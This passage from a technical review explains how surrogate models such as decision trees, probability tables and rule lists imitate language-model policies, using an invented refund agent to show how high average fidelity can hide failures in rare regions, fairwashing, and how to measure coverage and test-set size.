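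Language models also don't come with a Q function. For policies without one, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the target gives each action. The weight then depends on how much more likely the target's most likely action is than its least likely one, which measures the target's confidence rather than how serious a mistake would be. A refund agent might be certain how to greet a customer but unsure whether to pay out £5,000. The company would do better to set the weights itself.

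The original work on DAgger and VIPER did not involve language models. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to copy a human player of a racing game and a planning program that played Super Mario Bros., while Bastani and colleagues built VIPER for reinforcement learning policies. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a language model explains the DAgger tree but is not the target the tree copies. In 20 ambiguous situations in a search-and-rescue game, GPT-4 correctly predicted the agent's next action 90% of the time when given the agent's path through the tree, and 5% of the time when given examples of past actions instead. For an agent with a different strategy, the figures were 85% and 80%.

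### Tables of probabilities

If a language model's policy has few possible states, an analyst can copy its probabilities into a table instead of fitting a model. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses such tables to simulate large populations of agents playing a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's memory holds its own word and its partner's from its last three interactions. With two words to choose from, each interaction has four possible outcomes, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 memory states.

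For each state, the researchers describe the memory in a prompt, record the model's probability for each allowed word as the next token, rescale these probabilities to add up to one, and store them in a table. A simulated agent looks up its state and samples a word from the stored probabilities, without calling the model. The table covers every state, so the surrogate can't reach one that is missing from its data. The noise ceiling doesn't apply either, because the table reproduces the target's randomness.

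The same table can describe a population too large to simulate agent by agent. Let xₖ be the share of agents in memory state k, and let Pₖ(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. Then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term counts agents whose memories change when they interact, and the second counts those who end up in state k.

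The best evidence that such tables are faithful comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They had Microsoft's Phi-4 write 1,000 answers in each of the 64 states with a full three-interaction memory, and compared the answers with the table. The difference was significant at the 5% level in four states, and chance alone would produce about three. The test was fairly sensitive, but it would often miss differences of less than three percentage points where the two words were about equally likely.

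Small errors could still add up, because each word an agent picks enters another agent's memory. Flint and colleagues therefore also compared whole populations, in two cases with Phi-4 and one with Llama 3.1 70B. A similar share of populations settled on a given word whether the answers came from the table or were generated. But they ran only 50 populations with generated answers per data point for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

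The 2026 study applies the method to Phi-4 and three other models. It confirms that the equation reproduces the results of simulations, but those simulations use the same tables, so this tests the equation and not how accurately the tables represent the models.

The method works only for small, closed tasks. With three words instead of two, the table needs 820 states, and there are too many possible refund conversations to list. The model must also answer before it reasons. If it reasons first, its choice depends on what it has just written, and there is no single next-token probability to read.

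*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses an even simpler surrogate, a curve that describes how an agent's choice of opinion depends on the majority. The curve has two parameters, one for the pull of the majority and one for the agent's own bias. The same type of curve fitted three models, including GPT-5 mini, in populations of 20 to 500 agents. But the bias tended to shrink in larger populations, so parameters fitted at one size may not be right for another.

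### Proving that a policy is safe

A small surrogate makes it possible to prove things about a policy instead of just testing it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a neural network that played a simplified version of Pong. The tree scored perfectly in test games, but a program that checked all possible starting positions found one from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They added a node to fix this, and the program then proved in under five seconds that the corrected tree never loses.

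The original network did not have this fault, though it may have had others. So a fault in a surrogate is not evidence of a fault in its target, and proving the surrogate safe doesn't show that the target is safe.

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) avoid this problem by querying the language model itself in every state it can reach. The policies are *memoryless*, meaning the model sees only the current state. Their tool describes the state in a prompt, reads an action from the answer, works out which states could follow, and repeats this for each one. A program called Storm then calculates the exact probability of an event such as running out of fuel.

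They tested five small open models on three tasks. In the taxi task, three models were certain to run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, four models fell into the water with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a reinforcement learning policy. Mistral 7B never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because its policy could reach only four states and the goal was six moves away.

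These results contain no surrogate error, because the target model answered in every state. They are exact only for one prompt, one way of reading the answers and one random seed. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed so that the model always gave the same answer in the same state, and it might act differently with another seed. The method is also slow. One model took over four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on a simple stock-trading task.

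### Program distillation

*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) uses a language model to write a program that can act without it. The model is given a simple starting program for a task, rewrites it, gets the new version's score, and tries again. A new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher. Across 27 control tasks, the best programs, written with Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.204 for the starting programs and 0.656 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

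Despite its name, this procedure doesn't try to make the program agree with the language model. The main results are scores and running times, not how often the program picks the action the model would have picked. The experiment that comes closest to testing what passes from the model to the program used one model to run the trials and another to propose the programs. Scores were 0.718 and 0.705 with the two proposers that did better on their own, and 0.642 and 0.646 with the two weaker ones. So better models propose better programs, but a program can be good without acting like the model that wrote it. Zheng and colleagues point out that the program may even outperform the model on tasks where a slow response hurts performance.

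In the refund example, a program that the company chose because it handles requests correctly wouldn't reproduce the model's mistakes, so an auditor couldn't use it to study the model. If the company replaced the model with the program, the auditor could examine the program directly and wouldn't need a surrogate.

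## How high average fidelity hides failures in rare cases

In the invented refund example, the decision tree agrees with the model on 97% of requests. The model escalates only 4,000 of the 100,000 requests it receives each month, so a surrogate that never predicted an escalation would agree on 96%, just one percentage point less than the tree. To see what the tree has learned, an analyst has to look at which requests it gets wrong.

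### The errors behind the 97%

A *confusion matrix* counts every combination of the surrogate's prediction and the target's decision. Suppose the refund tree has this matrix for one month:

| | Model escalates | Model doesn't escalate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree predicts escalation | 1,600 | 600 | 2,200 |
| Tree predicts no escalation | 2,400 | 95,400 | 97,800 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

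The tree and the model agree on 1,600 + 95,400 = 97,000 requests. The tree misses 2,400 escalations and raises 600 false alarms. Four standard measures describe these errors better than fidelity does:

- *Recall* is the share of the model's escalations that the tree predicts: 1,600 / 4,000 = 40%.
- *Precision* is the share of the tree's predicted escalations that the model does escalate: 1,600 / 2,200 = 73%.
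- *F1* combines the two and is low if either is low: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.52.
- *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If the tree and the model kept their overall escalation rates but picked requests at random, they would agree on 0.04 × 0.022 + 0.96 × 0.978 = 94.0% of requests. Kappa divides the actual excess over this figure by the largest possible excess: (0.970 − 0.940) / (1 − 0.940) = 0.50.

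A surrogate that never predicts an escalation has a recall and a kappa of zero. The tree scores much higher on both, but it still misses most escalations.

The misses outnumber the false alarms four to one, so the errors don't cancel out. If the company used the tree to forecast staffing, it would plan for 2,200 escalations instead of 4,000. If it uses the tree to send requests straight to a human, precision matters more, and the model would not have escalated 27% of the requests the tree flags.

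F1 ignores the cases that neither the model nor the tree escalates, so it depends on which decision we treat as the one of interest. If we choose "not escalated", the same matrix gives an F1 of 0.98. Fidelity, precision, F1 and kappa also change with the mix of test cases. On a test set in which the model escalates half of the requests, a tree with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms (600 in 96,000, or 0.6%) would have a fidelity of only 70%. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the model's decision rates on the same test set.

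### How wrong a surrogate can be in a small region

Let e be the surrogate's overall disagreement rate, and let p be the share of inputs that fall in some region. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates inside and outside the region:

e = p × e_region + (1 − p) × e_rest

The rate outside can't be negative, so p × e_region is at most e. A disagreement rate also can't exceed 1, so

e_region ≤ min(1, e / p)

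The worst case is that all the surrogate's errors fall in the region. The table shows how bad this can be.

| Region's share of inputs | Highest possible regional disagreement at 97% fidelity | At 99% fidelity | At 99.9% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A surrogate with 97% fidelity can be wrong about every input in a region that makes up 3% or less of the total. The model escalates 4% of requests, so the tree could have been wrong about up to 75% of the escalated requests, and it is wrong about 60% of them.

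An analyst can also use the bound to calculate the average fidelity needed to guarantee a given fidelity in one region. For 90% fidelity in a region with 0.5% of the inputs, the overall disagreement rate must be at most 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.05%, so average fidelity must be at least 99.95%. None of the surrogates of language models described so far comes close to that on a varied set of inputs, so the analyst has to measure fidelity in a region this small separately.

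Legal threats are such a region. The example of growing a tree assumed that they appear in 2% of requests, but from here on, suppose they appear in only 500 requests a month, or 0.5%. The model escalates 300 of these requests and the tree escalates none. The tree matches the model only on the other 200, so its regional fidelity is 40%. Correcting all 300 errors would raise the tree's average fidelity only from 97% to 97.3%.

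The tree also misrepresents the policy. The model escalates 60% of legal threats and 3.7% of other requests, while the tree escalates 0% and 2.2% of each. A legal threat makes escalation about 16 times as likely, but a manager who relied on the tree would conclude that it makes escalation slightly less likely.

### Why fitting neglects rare regions

CART chooses the question that most reduces Gini impurity. When there are two possible decisions, the reduction simplifies to

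reduction = 2w(1 − w)(a − b)²

where w is the share of inputs for which the answer to the question is yes, and a and b are the escalation rates among the yes and no answers. The squared term rewards questions that separate the decisions well, but the first part shrinks almost in proportion to the size of the region. However extreme the model's behaviour in a region with 0.1% of the inputs, isolating it can't reduce impurity by more than 0.002.

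For legal threats, w is 0.005, a is 0.6 and b is 0.037, so splitting on them reduces impurity by about 0.0032, compared with 0.0128 when they made up 2% of requests. Splitting on large amounts still reduces impurity by about 0.0057, so CART now splits on the amount first.

CART may still split on legal threats further down, but each request can pass through only four splits. Each earlier split can also spread the 500 legal threats across more nodes, so there is less to gain from isolating those in any one node.

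A minimum leaf size of 1% would rule out a leaf for legal threats. An optimal-tree search can leave it out too. A leaf that predicts escalation for all legal threats would replace 300 misses with 200 false alarms, a gain of 0.1 points, which is less than the penalty of 0.5 points per leaf. A small neural model's training loss is also a sum over all examples, and legal threats make up only 0.5% of them.

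Giving legal threats more weight in the fitting would fix this, but only if the analyst already knows that they matter. It would also probably lower fidelity on other cases, because the tree's size is limited and a new question would have to replace an existing one.

Missing inputs are a second cause, and reweighting can't fix them. If the tree uses only the structured fields, and requests with legal threats have much the same field values as other requests, the tree gets the highest average fidelity by predicting "no escalation" for nearly all requests with threats, however deep it is and however much data it has. One way to distinguish the two causes is to refit the tree with a heavy weight on requests with legal threats. If the new tree can predict escalation for these requests only by also predicting it for many similar requests without threats, it probably lacks an input.

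Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for this second cause in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They fitted surrogates to models that make predictions from tabular data, and compared fidelity between groups of people. SHAP, which explains one prediction at a time, had no fidelity gap between groups when it used all of the target's features, because its explanations then reproduce the target's output exactly. Gaps appeared when it used only some of the features. For surrogates of the whole policy, the gap varied with the number of features, without a clear pattern.

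A region is hardest to imitate when the right answer there follows a different rule than elsewhere. In simulations by Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, the fidelity gap between two groups reached 27.6 percentage points when the outcome depended on the inputs in a very different way in one group. The gap was at most 1.6 points when one group was merely scarce in the training data. But the surrogates were LIME models, each fitted around a single input, so a scarce group didn't have to share a surrogate's limited capacity with a common one. Omitting a variable also produced a gap of at most 1.6 points, but the target model lacked that variable too, so this result doesn't show what happens when the target uses information that the surrogate lacks.

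### Fidelity and F1 for guard models

The choice of measure matters a great deal for the rules that Gajcin and colleagues fitted to LlamaGuard, with GELPE's built from words and GloVE's from concepts. On the four data sets that mix harmful and harmless text, the results were:

| Data set | GELPE fidelity | GELPE F1 | GloVE fidelity | GloVE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 63% | 0.08 | 60% | 0.66 |
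| BeaverTails | 73% | 0.16 | 73% | 0.70 |
| OpenAIMod | 68% | 0.28 | 57% | 0.67 |
| SafeRLHF | 61% | 0.75 | 70% | 0.73 |

By fidelity, the two methods tie on BeaverTails and GELPE is slightly ahead on XSTest. By F1, GELPE fails on both. One can work out why, because fidelity and F1 together determine how often the rules and LlamaGuard both flagged a text:

share flagged by both = F1 × (1 − fidelity) / (2 × (1 − F1))

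For GELPE on XSTest, the share of texts that both the rules and LlamaGuard flagged is 0.08 × 0.37 / (2 × 0.92), or about 1.6%. Nearly all of its 63% fidelity comes from texts that both passed. For GloVE, the share is about 39%, so most of its 60% fidelity comes from texts that both flagged. The two rule sets have almost the same fidelity but match LlamaGuard on largely different kinds of text, and an auditor who wanted to know what LlamaGuard blocks would learn almost nothing from GELPE's rules.

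The opposite problem occurs on SafeRLHF, where GELPE has the higher F1 but the same calculation suggests that the rules and LlamaGuard both passed at most about 5% of texts as harmless. F1 doesn't count those texts, so a rule set that flags almost everything can score well.

When Gajcin and colleagues removed GloVE's entailment check, fidelity to LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod rose to 73%, but F1 fell from 0.60 to zero. An F1 of zero means the rules and LlamaGuard never flagged the same text. Rules that flagged nothing would produce both scores if LlamaGuard passed 73% of the texts.

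### Fidelity gaps between groups of people

Neither measure shows whether a surrogate works equally well for different kinds of input. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this on four data sets covering income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. None of their targets was a language model. For each target, they compared the surrogate's average fidelity with its lowest fidelity for any group defined by sex or race.

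The largest shortfall for a surrogate of a whole policy was 13.5 percentage points, for an additive model of a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. The largest shortfall for a decision tree was 11.5 points, with the same network as the target. On the other three data sets, neither kind of surrogate had a shortfall above 1.5 points. The law-student data had five racial groups, some of them small, while the other data sets had only two groups each. The bound above allows larger shortfalls in smaller groups.

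The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority, so an analyst who checks only the smallest groups can miss a problem. Adding training examples from the minority does not reliably close the gap between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues repeated minority examples until every group was equally common in the tree's training data. This reduced the gap in some cases, left it about the same in most, and made it much larger in one.

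Average fidelity can also hide gaps between groups when a decision is rare. For one model that predicted deaths in intensive care, the tree's fidelity for men and women differed by only 1.2 points. Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how often the tree gave a higher score to a patient the model predicted would die than to one it predicted would survive, and on this measure the gap was 8.1 points. Few patients die, so a tree can rank those patients badly for one sex and still match the model's predictions for nearly everyone.

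### Choosing a surrogate that looks harmless

So far the failures have been accidents of fitting. A company can also produce them on purpose, because many different surrogates may have nearly the same fidelity and the company can pick the most flattering. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave this practice its name. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and searched for rule lists that minimise

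(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A higher β puts more weight on looking fair. For each setting, the search gives the company 50 good rule lists to choose from. The rule lists imitated random forests, one of which predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 and had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. The best rule list that at least halved this had an unfairness of 0.058 and matched the forest on 90.8% of people. On data about reoffending, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, low enough that an auditor might well reject the rule list.

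In the follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found surrogates that hid unfairness better. Their logistic regressions were less than half as unfair as the models they imitated, with fidelity above 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% on four data sets. The surrogates did about as well on people whose cases were not used in the fitting, so a fresh test sample would usually not expose them. Many also worked for other models. One surrogate matched the neural network it was fitted to on 95% of people, and three other types of model on 93% to 95%.

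Average fidelity is a weak defence against a surrogate that hides a gap between groups, because hiding the gap can lower the average only slightly. If a model's rates of favourable decisions differ by 13 points between two groups, a company can remove the gap from a perfect surrogate by changing its answers for 13% of the smaller group. If that group is a tenth of the population, average fidelity falls by 1.3 points. As with legal threats, the smaller the group, the less average fidelity falls when the surrogate misrepresents its treatment.

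The 2021 study suggests reporting a range of unfairness values instead of a single surrogate's. An auditor can set a minimum fidelity and compute the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates that meet it. If the range is wide, the surrogate a company presents is poor evidence of whether its model is fair.

A surrogate can also mislead even when it always agrees with its target. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with two features that always have the same value. The target uses the one it shouldn't, such as race, and the surrogate uses the other, which is acceptable. Fidelity is 100% in every region, but the surrogate doesn't show which feature the target uses.

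They then tested how people react to such surrogates. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend on bail, and three surrogates of it with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%. Each of 41 law students saw either the model itself or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
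|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with relevant criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The most faithful surrogate was the one that revealed the problem, but its fidelity was only 0.7 points higher than that of the most reassuring surrogate, a gap that would not worry anyone who looked only at fidelity.

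### What regional reporting can catch

*Washing The Unwashable* proposes a test for fairwashing that needs only the decisions of the model and the surrogate. The auditor makes a separate confusion matrix for each group and measures how much the matrices differ. To hide a gap between the groups, a surrogate usually has to give one group more favourable answers than the model does and the other group fewer, which makes the matrices diverge. In experiments with models for three tabular data sets, the matrices diverged much more for fairwashed surrogates than for honest ones. Surrogates designed to pass the test could do so only by leaving a gap of more than 10 percentage points between the groups, so they still looked unfair.

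Their analysis also shows why an honest surrogate tends to understate differences between groups. Suppose the surrogate has the same recall T and the same false-alarm rate F in both groups. If the model escalates a share r of a group's requests, the surrogate escalates T × r + F × (1 − r) of them. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

gap shown by surrogate = (T − F) × gap in the model

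For the refund tree, T is 0.40 and F is 0.006, so the tree would show only about 39% of any real gap. If the model escalates 9% of requests from new customers and 3% of the rest, the tree would show a gap of 2.4 percentage points instead of 6. An auditor who finds a small gap in a surrogate with low recall should therefore not conclude that the model's gap is small.

Separate matrices for legal threats and all other requests would expose the tree's failure, since its recall is 0% on legal threats and 43% on the rest. But someone must first think to treat legal threats as a separate region, and a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about five of them. A difference between matrices also doesn't prove bad intent. The tree misses legal threats even though nobody tried to hide how the model treats them.

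The test can't detect the innocent-looking surrogate in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, because a surrogate that never disagrees with its target has a perfect matrix for every group. They suggest letting people explore a surrogate region by region, for example by asking for separate rules for each race. Of the six law students who could do this, only one trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to establish much. An analyst who can write the inputs can instead break the link between the two features, for example with simulated requests that pair legal threats with small amounts.

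## Measuring what a surrogate covers

If researchers reported how much of the policy a surrogate and its test cover, they would expose gaps like the refund tree's failure on legal threats. But they use "coverage" for several different quantities, and a surrogate can score nearly 100% on one and nearly zero on another.

### Meanings of coverage

| Term | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Answer coverage | Share of inputs on which the surrogate gives a prediction instead of abstaining | P(c(x) ≥ τ) |
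| Test coverage | Share of the operating distribution in regions with enough test cases to bound regional fidelity | sum of wᵣ over regions with nᵣ ≥ n_min |
| Rule coverage | Share of inputs that meet the conditions of one rule | P(A(x) = 1) |
| Conformal coverage | Share of inputs for which a set of predicted decisions contains the target's decision | P(y ∈ C(x)) |

Here c(x) is the surrogate's confidence on input x, and τ is the confidence below which it abstains. Region r makes up a share wᵣ of the operating distribution and has nᵣ test cases. The smallest number of test cases the analyst accepts for a region is n_min. A(x) is 1 if x meets the rule's conditions, y is the target's decision, and C(x) is the set of predicted decisions.

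The refund tree gives a prediction for every request, so its answer coverage is 100%. If the analyst tests it on 1,000 random requests and requires 60 cases per region, there are too few legal threats for that region to count as tested, and test coverage is at most 99.5%. That still sounds high, so a report should name the untested regions as well as give their total share.

Rule coverage comes from work on explaining single decisions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that almost guarantees the model's answer whatever the rest of the input contains. For one model that classified reviews, the presence of "not" and "bad" virtually guaranteed the answer "positive". They measure a rule by its coverage and its precision:

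precision = P(model gives the same answer to z as to x | A(z) = 1)

Here x is the input to explain and z is a randomly altered copy of it. "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" selects the rule with the highest coverage among those with at least 95% precision. Unlike a LIME explanation, an anchor makes clear where it applies. A reader who learns from LIME that "not" made one review positive may wrongly expect it to do the same in the next.

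Adding conditions to a rule usually raises its precision and lowers its coverage (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *MAnchors*). Checking each candidate rule also takes many calls to the model. *MAnchors* reuses rules from similar inputs, which reduced the number of samples needed to explain Llama 3 8B by 87%.

*Anchors* measures a rule's coverage as the share of altered copies it applies to, not the share of real traffic. A rule about legal threats might apply to half of the altered copies of a threatening letter but to only 0.5% of real requests. High coverage can be misleading even when measured on real inputs. An earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), found that two simple rules covered 65% of inputs on one data set and 81% on another, with high precision. But a rule can be both broad and precise just because most decisions are the same. In the invented refund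 example, the rule "if there is no legal threat, don't escalate" applies to 99.5% of requests and is right on 96.3% of them. It meets the 95% precision standard but misses 3,700 of the 4,000 escalations.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in yet another sense, to mean the share of test cases that a local surrogate fits acceptably well.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

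*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) defines coverage as the size of the region a surrogate tries to imitate. A global surrogate has full coverage and a local one has little. The paper describes a three-way trade-off between coverage, fidelity and complexity. In a smaller region, a surrogate can be more faithful at the same complexity, or simpler at the same fidelity, but it applies to fewer inputs.

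An analyst can fix a surrogate's region, fidelity or complexity and study the other two. For a fixed region, the analyst can look for the most faithful linear model with at most k weights. For a minimum fidelity, the analyst can measure how much complexity a larger region requires. For a cap on complexity, the analyst can measure how fidelity falls as the region grows.

Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrated the last case with a neural network that classified points in two interlocking half-moons. They drew circles of different sizes around one point and fitted a logistic regression to the network's predictions inside each. Fidelity generally fell as the circle grew, and one feature's weight changed from negative to positive. The sign still changed when they repeated the fit 500 times at each size with new samples. So whether a feature seems to count for or against a decision can depend on the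 size of the region.

A surrogate doesn't always fit better over a smaller region. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) found that LIME's surrogates for half-moon data were less faithful close to the input than over a wide area. LIME samples from the whole data set and only gives nearby samples more weight, so features that matter everywhere can hide those that matter locally. Laugel and colleagues instead sampled around the nearest point where the model's decision changes, which raised average local fidelity from 0.67 to 0.85 on credit data and from 0.64 to 0.79 on news data.

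In the refund example, a small tree fitted only to requests with legal threats could probably imitate the model on those requests much better than the general tree does. The analyst could use it for the 0.5% of requests with threats and keep the general tree for the rest, though the description of the policy would then be longer. A region such as "requests with legal threats" is also easier to interpret than a circle, because a circle's radius doesn't show how many real requests fall inside it.

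### How many test cases a region needs

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the fidelity F in a region to within a margin m, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of test cases is

n = 1.96² × F × (1 − F) / m²

The product F × (1 − F) is largest when F is 50%, which gives 385 cases for a margin of five points. If F were 90%, 139 would be enough, but the analyst doesn't know F in advance.

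Legal threats make up 0.5% of requests, so a random test of 1,000 contains about five. To get 385, the analyst would need about 385 / 0.005 = 77,000 random requests, more than three quarters of a month's total. A test that selects only legal threats needs 385 requests. If the analyst calls the model several times per request to find its most frequent answer, the difference in the number of calls is even larger.

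Five cases can reveal a problem. The tree matches the model on only 40% of legal threats, so the chance that it matches on all five is about 1%, and an analyst who looks at the five separately will almost certainly notice the poor match. But five cases are too few to estimate fidelity precisely. If the tree matches on two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its regional fidelity runs from about 5% to 85%.

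Targeting legal threats requires a way to recognise them. A word search misses some, and the tree's fidelity on those may differ from its fidelity on the threats the search finds. One check is to read a random sample of the requests the search did not select.

### When a test finds no disagreement

If the surrogate matches the target on all n test cases, its disagreement rate in the region could still be above zero. Suppose the true rate is p. The chance of no disagreements in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

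p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, 60 matches in a row put an upper bound of about 5% on the disagreement rate, and 300 lower that bound to about 1%. Finding 60 legal threats would take a random sample of about 12,000 requests.

Medical researchers use the rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. With only five cases, it gives an upper bound of 60%, while the exact bound is 45%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works within subgroups, but can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. The same caution applies to surrogates, because 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate.

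Establishing very high reliability takes very large tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), nine combinations of a language model and a question template each had no failures in 100,000 cases when the majority of eight answers was taken as the model's answer. By the rule of three, each combination's failure rate is at most 0.003%, which means a reliability of at least 99.997%. Establishing "five nines", or 99.999%, would take 300,000 cases without a failure.

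*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) looks at clean results in a different way, by asking how well they distinguish a high failure rate from a low one. If the high rate is p₁ and the low rate is p₀, the likelihood ratio after n cases with no failures is

ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the clean result is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Five clean legal-threat cases are similarly weak evidence for a disagreement rate of 5% over one of 10%, with a ratio of 0.76. Sixty clean cases lower that ratio to 0.04.

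### Combining regions into one estimate

Targeted tests change the mix of cases. Suppose the analyst tests the refund tree on 385 legal threats and 615 other requests. The tree matches the model on 40% of the threats and 97.3% of the rest, so it matches on about 75% of the test cases. To recover average fidelity in use, the analyst weights each region by its share of the operating distribution:

average fidelity = sum of wᵣ × Fᵣ

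This is the *stratified estimator*. For the tree, it gives 0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 97.3% = 97.0%. If the analyst samples each region independently, the standard error is

standard error = √(sum of wᵣ² × Fᵣ × (1 − Fᵣ) / nᵣ)

This is 0.65 percentage points for the targeted test and 0.54 for a random test of 1,000 requests. The analyst therefore gets a good estimate for legal threats and loses only a little precision on the average.

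Two standard methods divide test cases between regions. *Proportional* allocation makes nᵣ, the number of cases in region r, proportional to wᵣ. *Neyman* allocation makes nᵣ proportional to wᵣ × Sᵣ, where Sᵣ = √(Fᵣ(1 − Fᵣ)) measures how much the results vary within the region. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives both by minimising a sum of terms aᵣ / nᵣ for a fixed total number of cases. The sum is smallest when nᵣ is proportional to √aᵣ. Setting aᵣ = wᵣ² minimises a worst-case error bound and gives proportional allocation, while setting aᵣ = wᵣ²Sᵣ² minimises the variance and gives Neyman allocation.

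Neither proportional nor Neyman allocation is suitable for finding out how a surrogate behaves in a rare region. With 1,000 cases, proportional allocation gives legal threats five. Neyman allocation gives them only 15, even after accounting for results that vary three times as much there as elsewhere. Both methods are designed to estimate the overall average accurately, and legal threats contribute very little to that average. An analyst who wants a regional estimate has to set a minimum number of cases for each region first, then divide the rest.

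Neyman allocation also depends on knowing Sᵣ. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) warns that with poor estimates of Sᵣ it can do worse than simple random sampling. A small pilot can easily misestimate Sᵣ in a rare region. If the first few cases all match, the estimated variation is zero and the formula assigns the region no more cases. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats the allocation as a series of decisions, because the same samples must be used to estimate both the variation and the average.

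### Fidelity against answer coverage

If a surrogate has a confidence score, it can abstain when the score is below a threshold τ and leave the decision to the target model or a person. The analyst then reports two numbers:

answer coverage = P(c(x) ≥ τ)

fidelity when answering = P(surrogate matches target | c(x) ≥ τ)

Raising τ lowers answer coverage and usually raises fidelity on the requests the surrogate still answers. Plotting fidelity against answer coverage for every τ gives a curve. A decision tree's confidence is usually the share of training examples in the leaf that received the predicted decision, so a tree with sixteen leaves has at most sixteen points on its curve.

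Suppose the refund tree abstains on 8% of requests, matches the model on 99% of those it answers, and would have matched it on 74% of the rest. If the tree answered every request, its fidelity would still be 0.92 × 99% + 0.08 × 74% = 97%. Abstaining would avoid 2,080 of its 3,000 errors a month and leave 920. A perfect confidence score would let the tree avoid all 3,000 by abstaining on only 3% of requests. If the score were random, fidelity on the answered requests would stay at 97% however often the tree abstained.

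The 99% fidelity doesn't show which requests the tree abstains on. If it abstains on all 500 legal threats, its failure there does no harm, because the model decides those requests itself. But the tree might answer all of them. Suppose the threats are spread across leaves where the model escalated only 2% of the training requests. The tree then predicts "don't escalate" with 98% confidence, and 300 of its 920 remaining errors are on legal threats. Answer coverage is 92% and fidelity when answering is 99% in both cases, so the analyst has to calculate both numbers separately for each region to tell the cases apart.

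Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that neural networks can make confident errors on small groups. They trained networks on five data sets where a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer, and let the networks abstain when unsure. Average accuracy rose on every data set as the networks answered fewer cases. But when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the misleading clue, accuracy in the worst group fell. Within that group, the network was wrong more often when it was more confident. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst.

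Jones and colleagues also compared each network with a reference that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them over the groups at random. The networks did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. Abstaining worked much better for networks trained to be about equally accurate in every group, and it raised their accuracy in all groups. These results concern accuracy, but abstaining can fail in the same way for fidelity. For example, a surrogate that relies on the refund amount may be most confident about legal threats over small sums, and wrong about them. It is therefore safer to improve the surrogate in weak regions than to rely on it to abstain there.

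### Predicting success and predicting decisions

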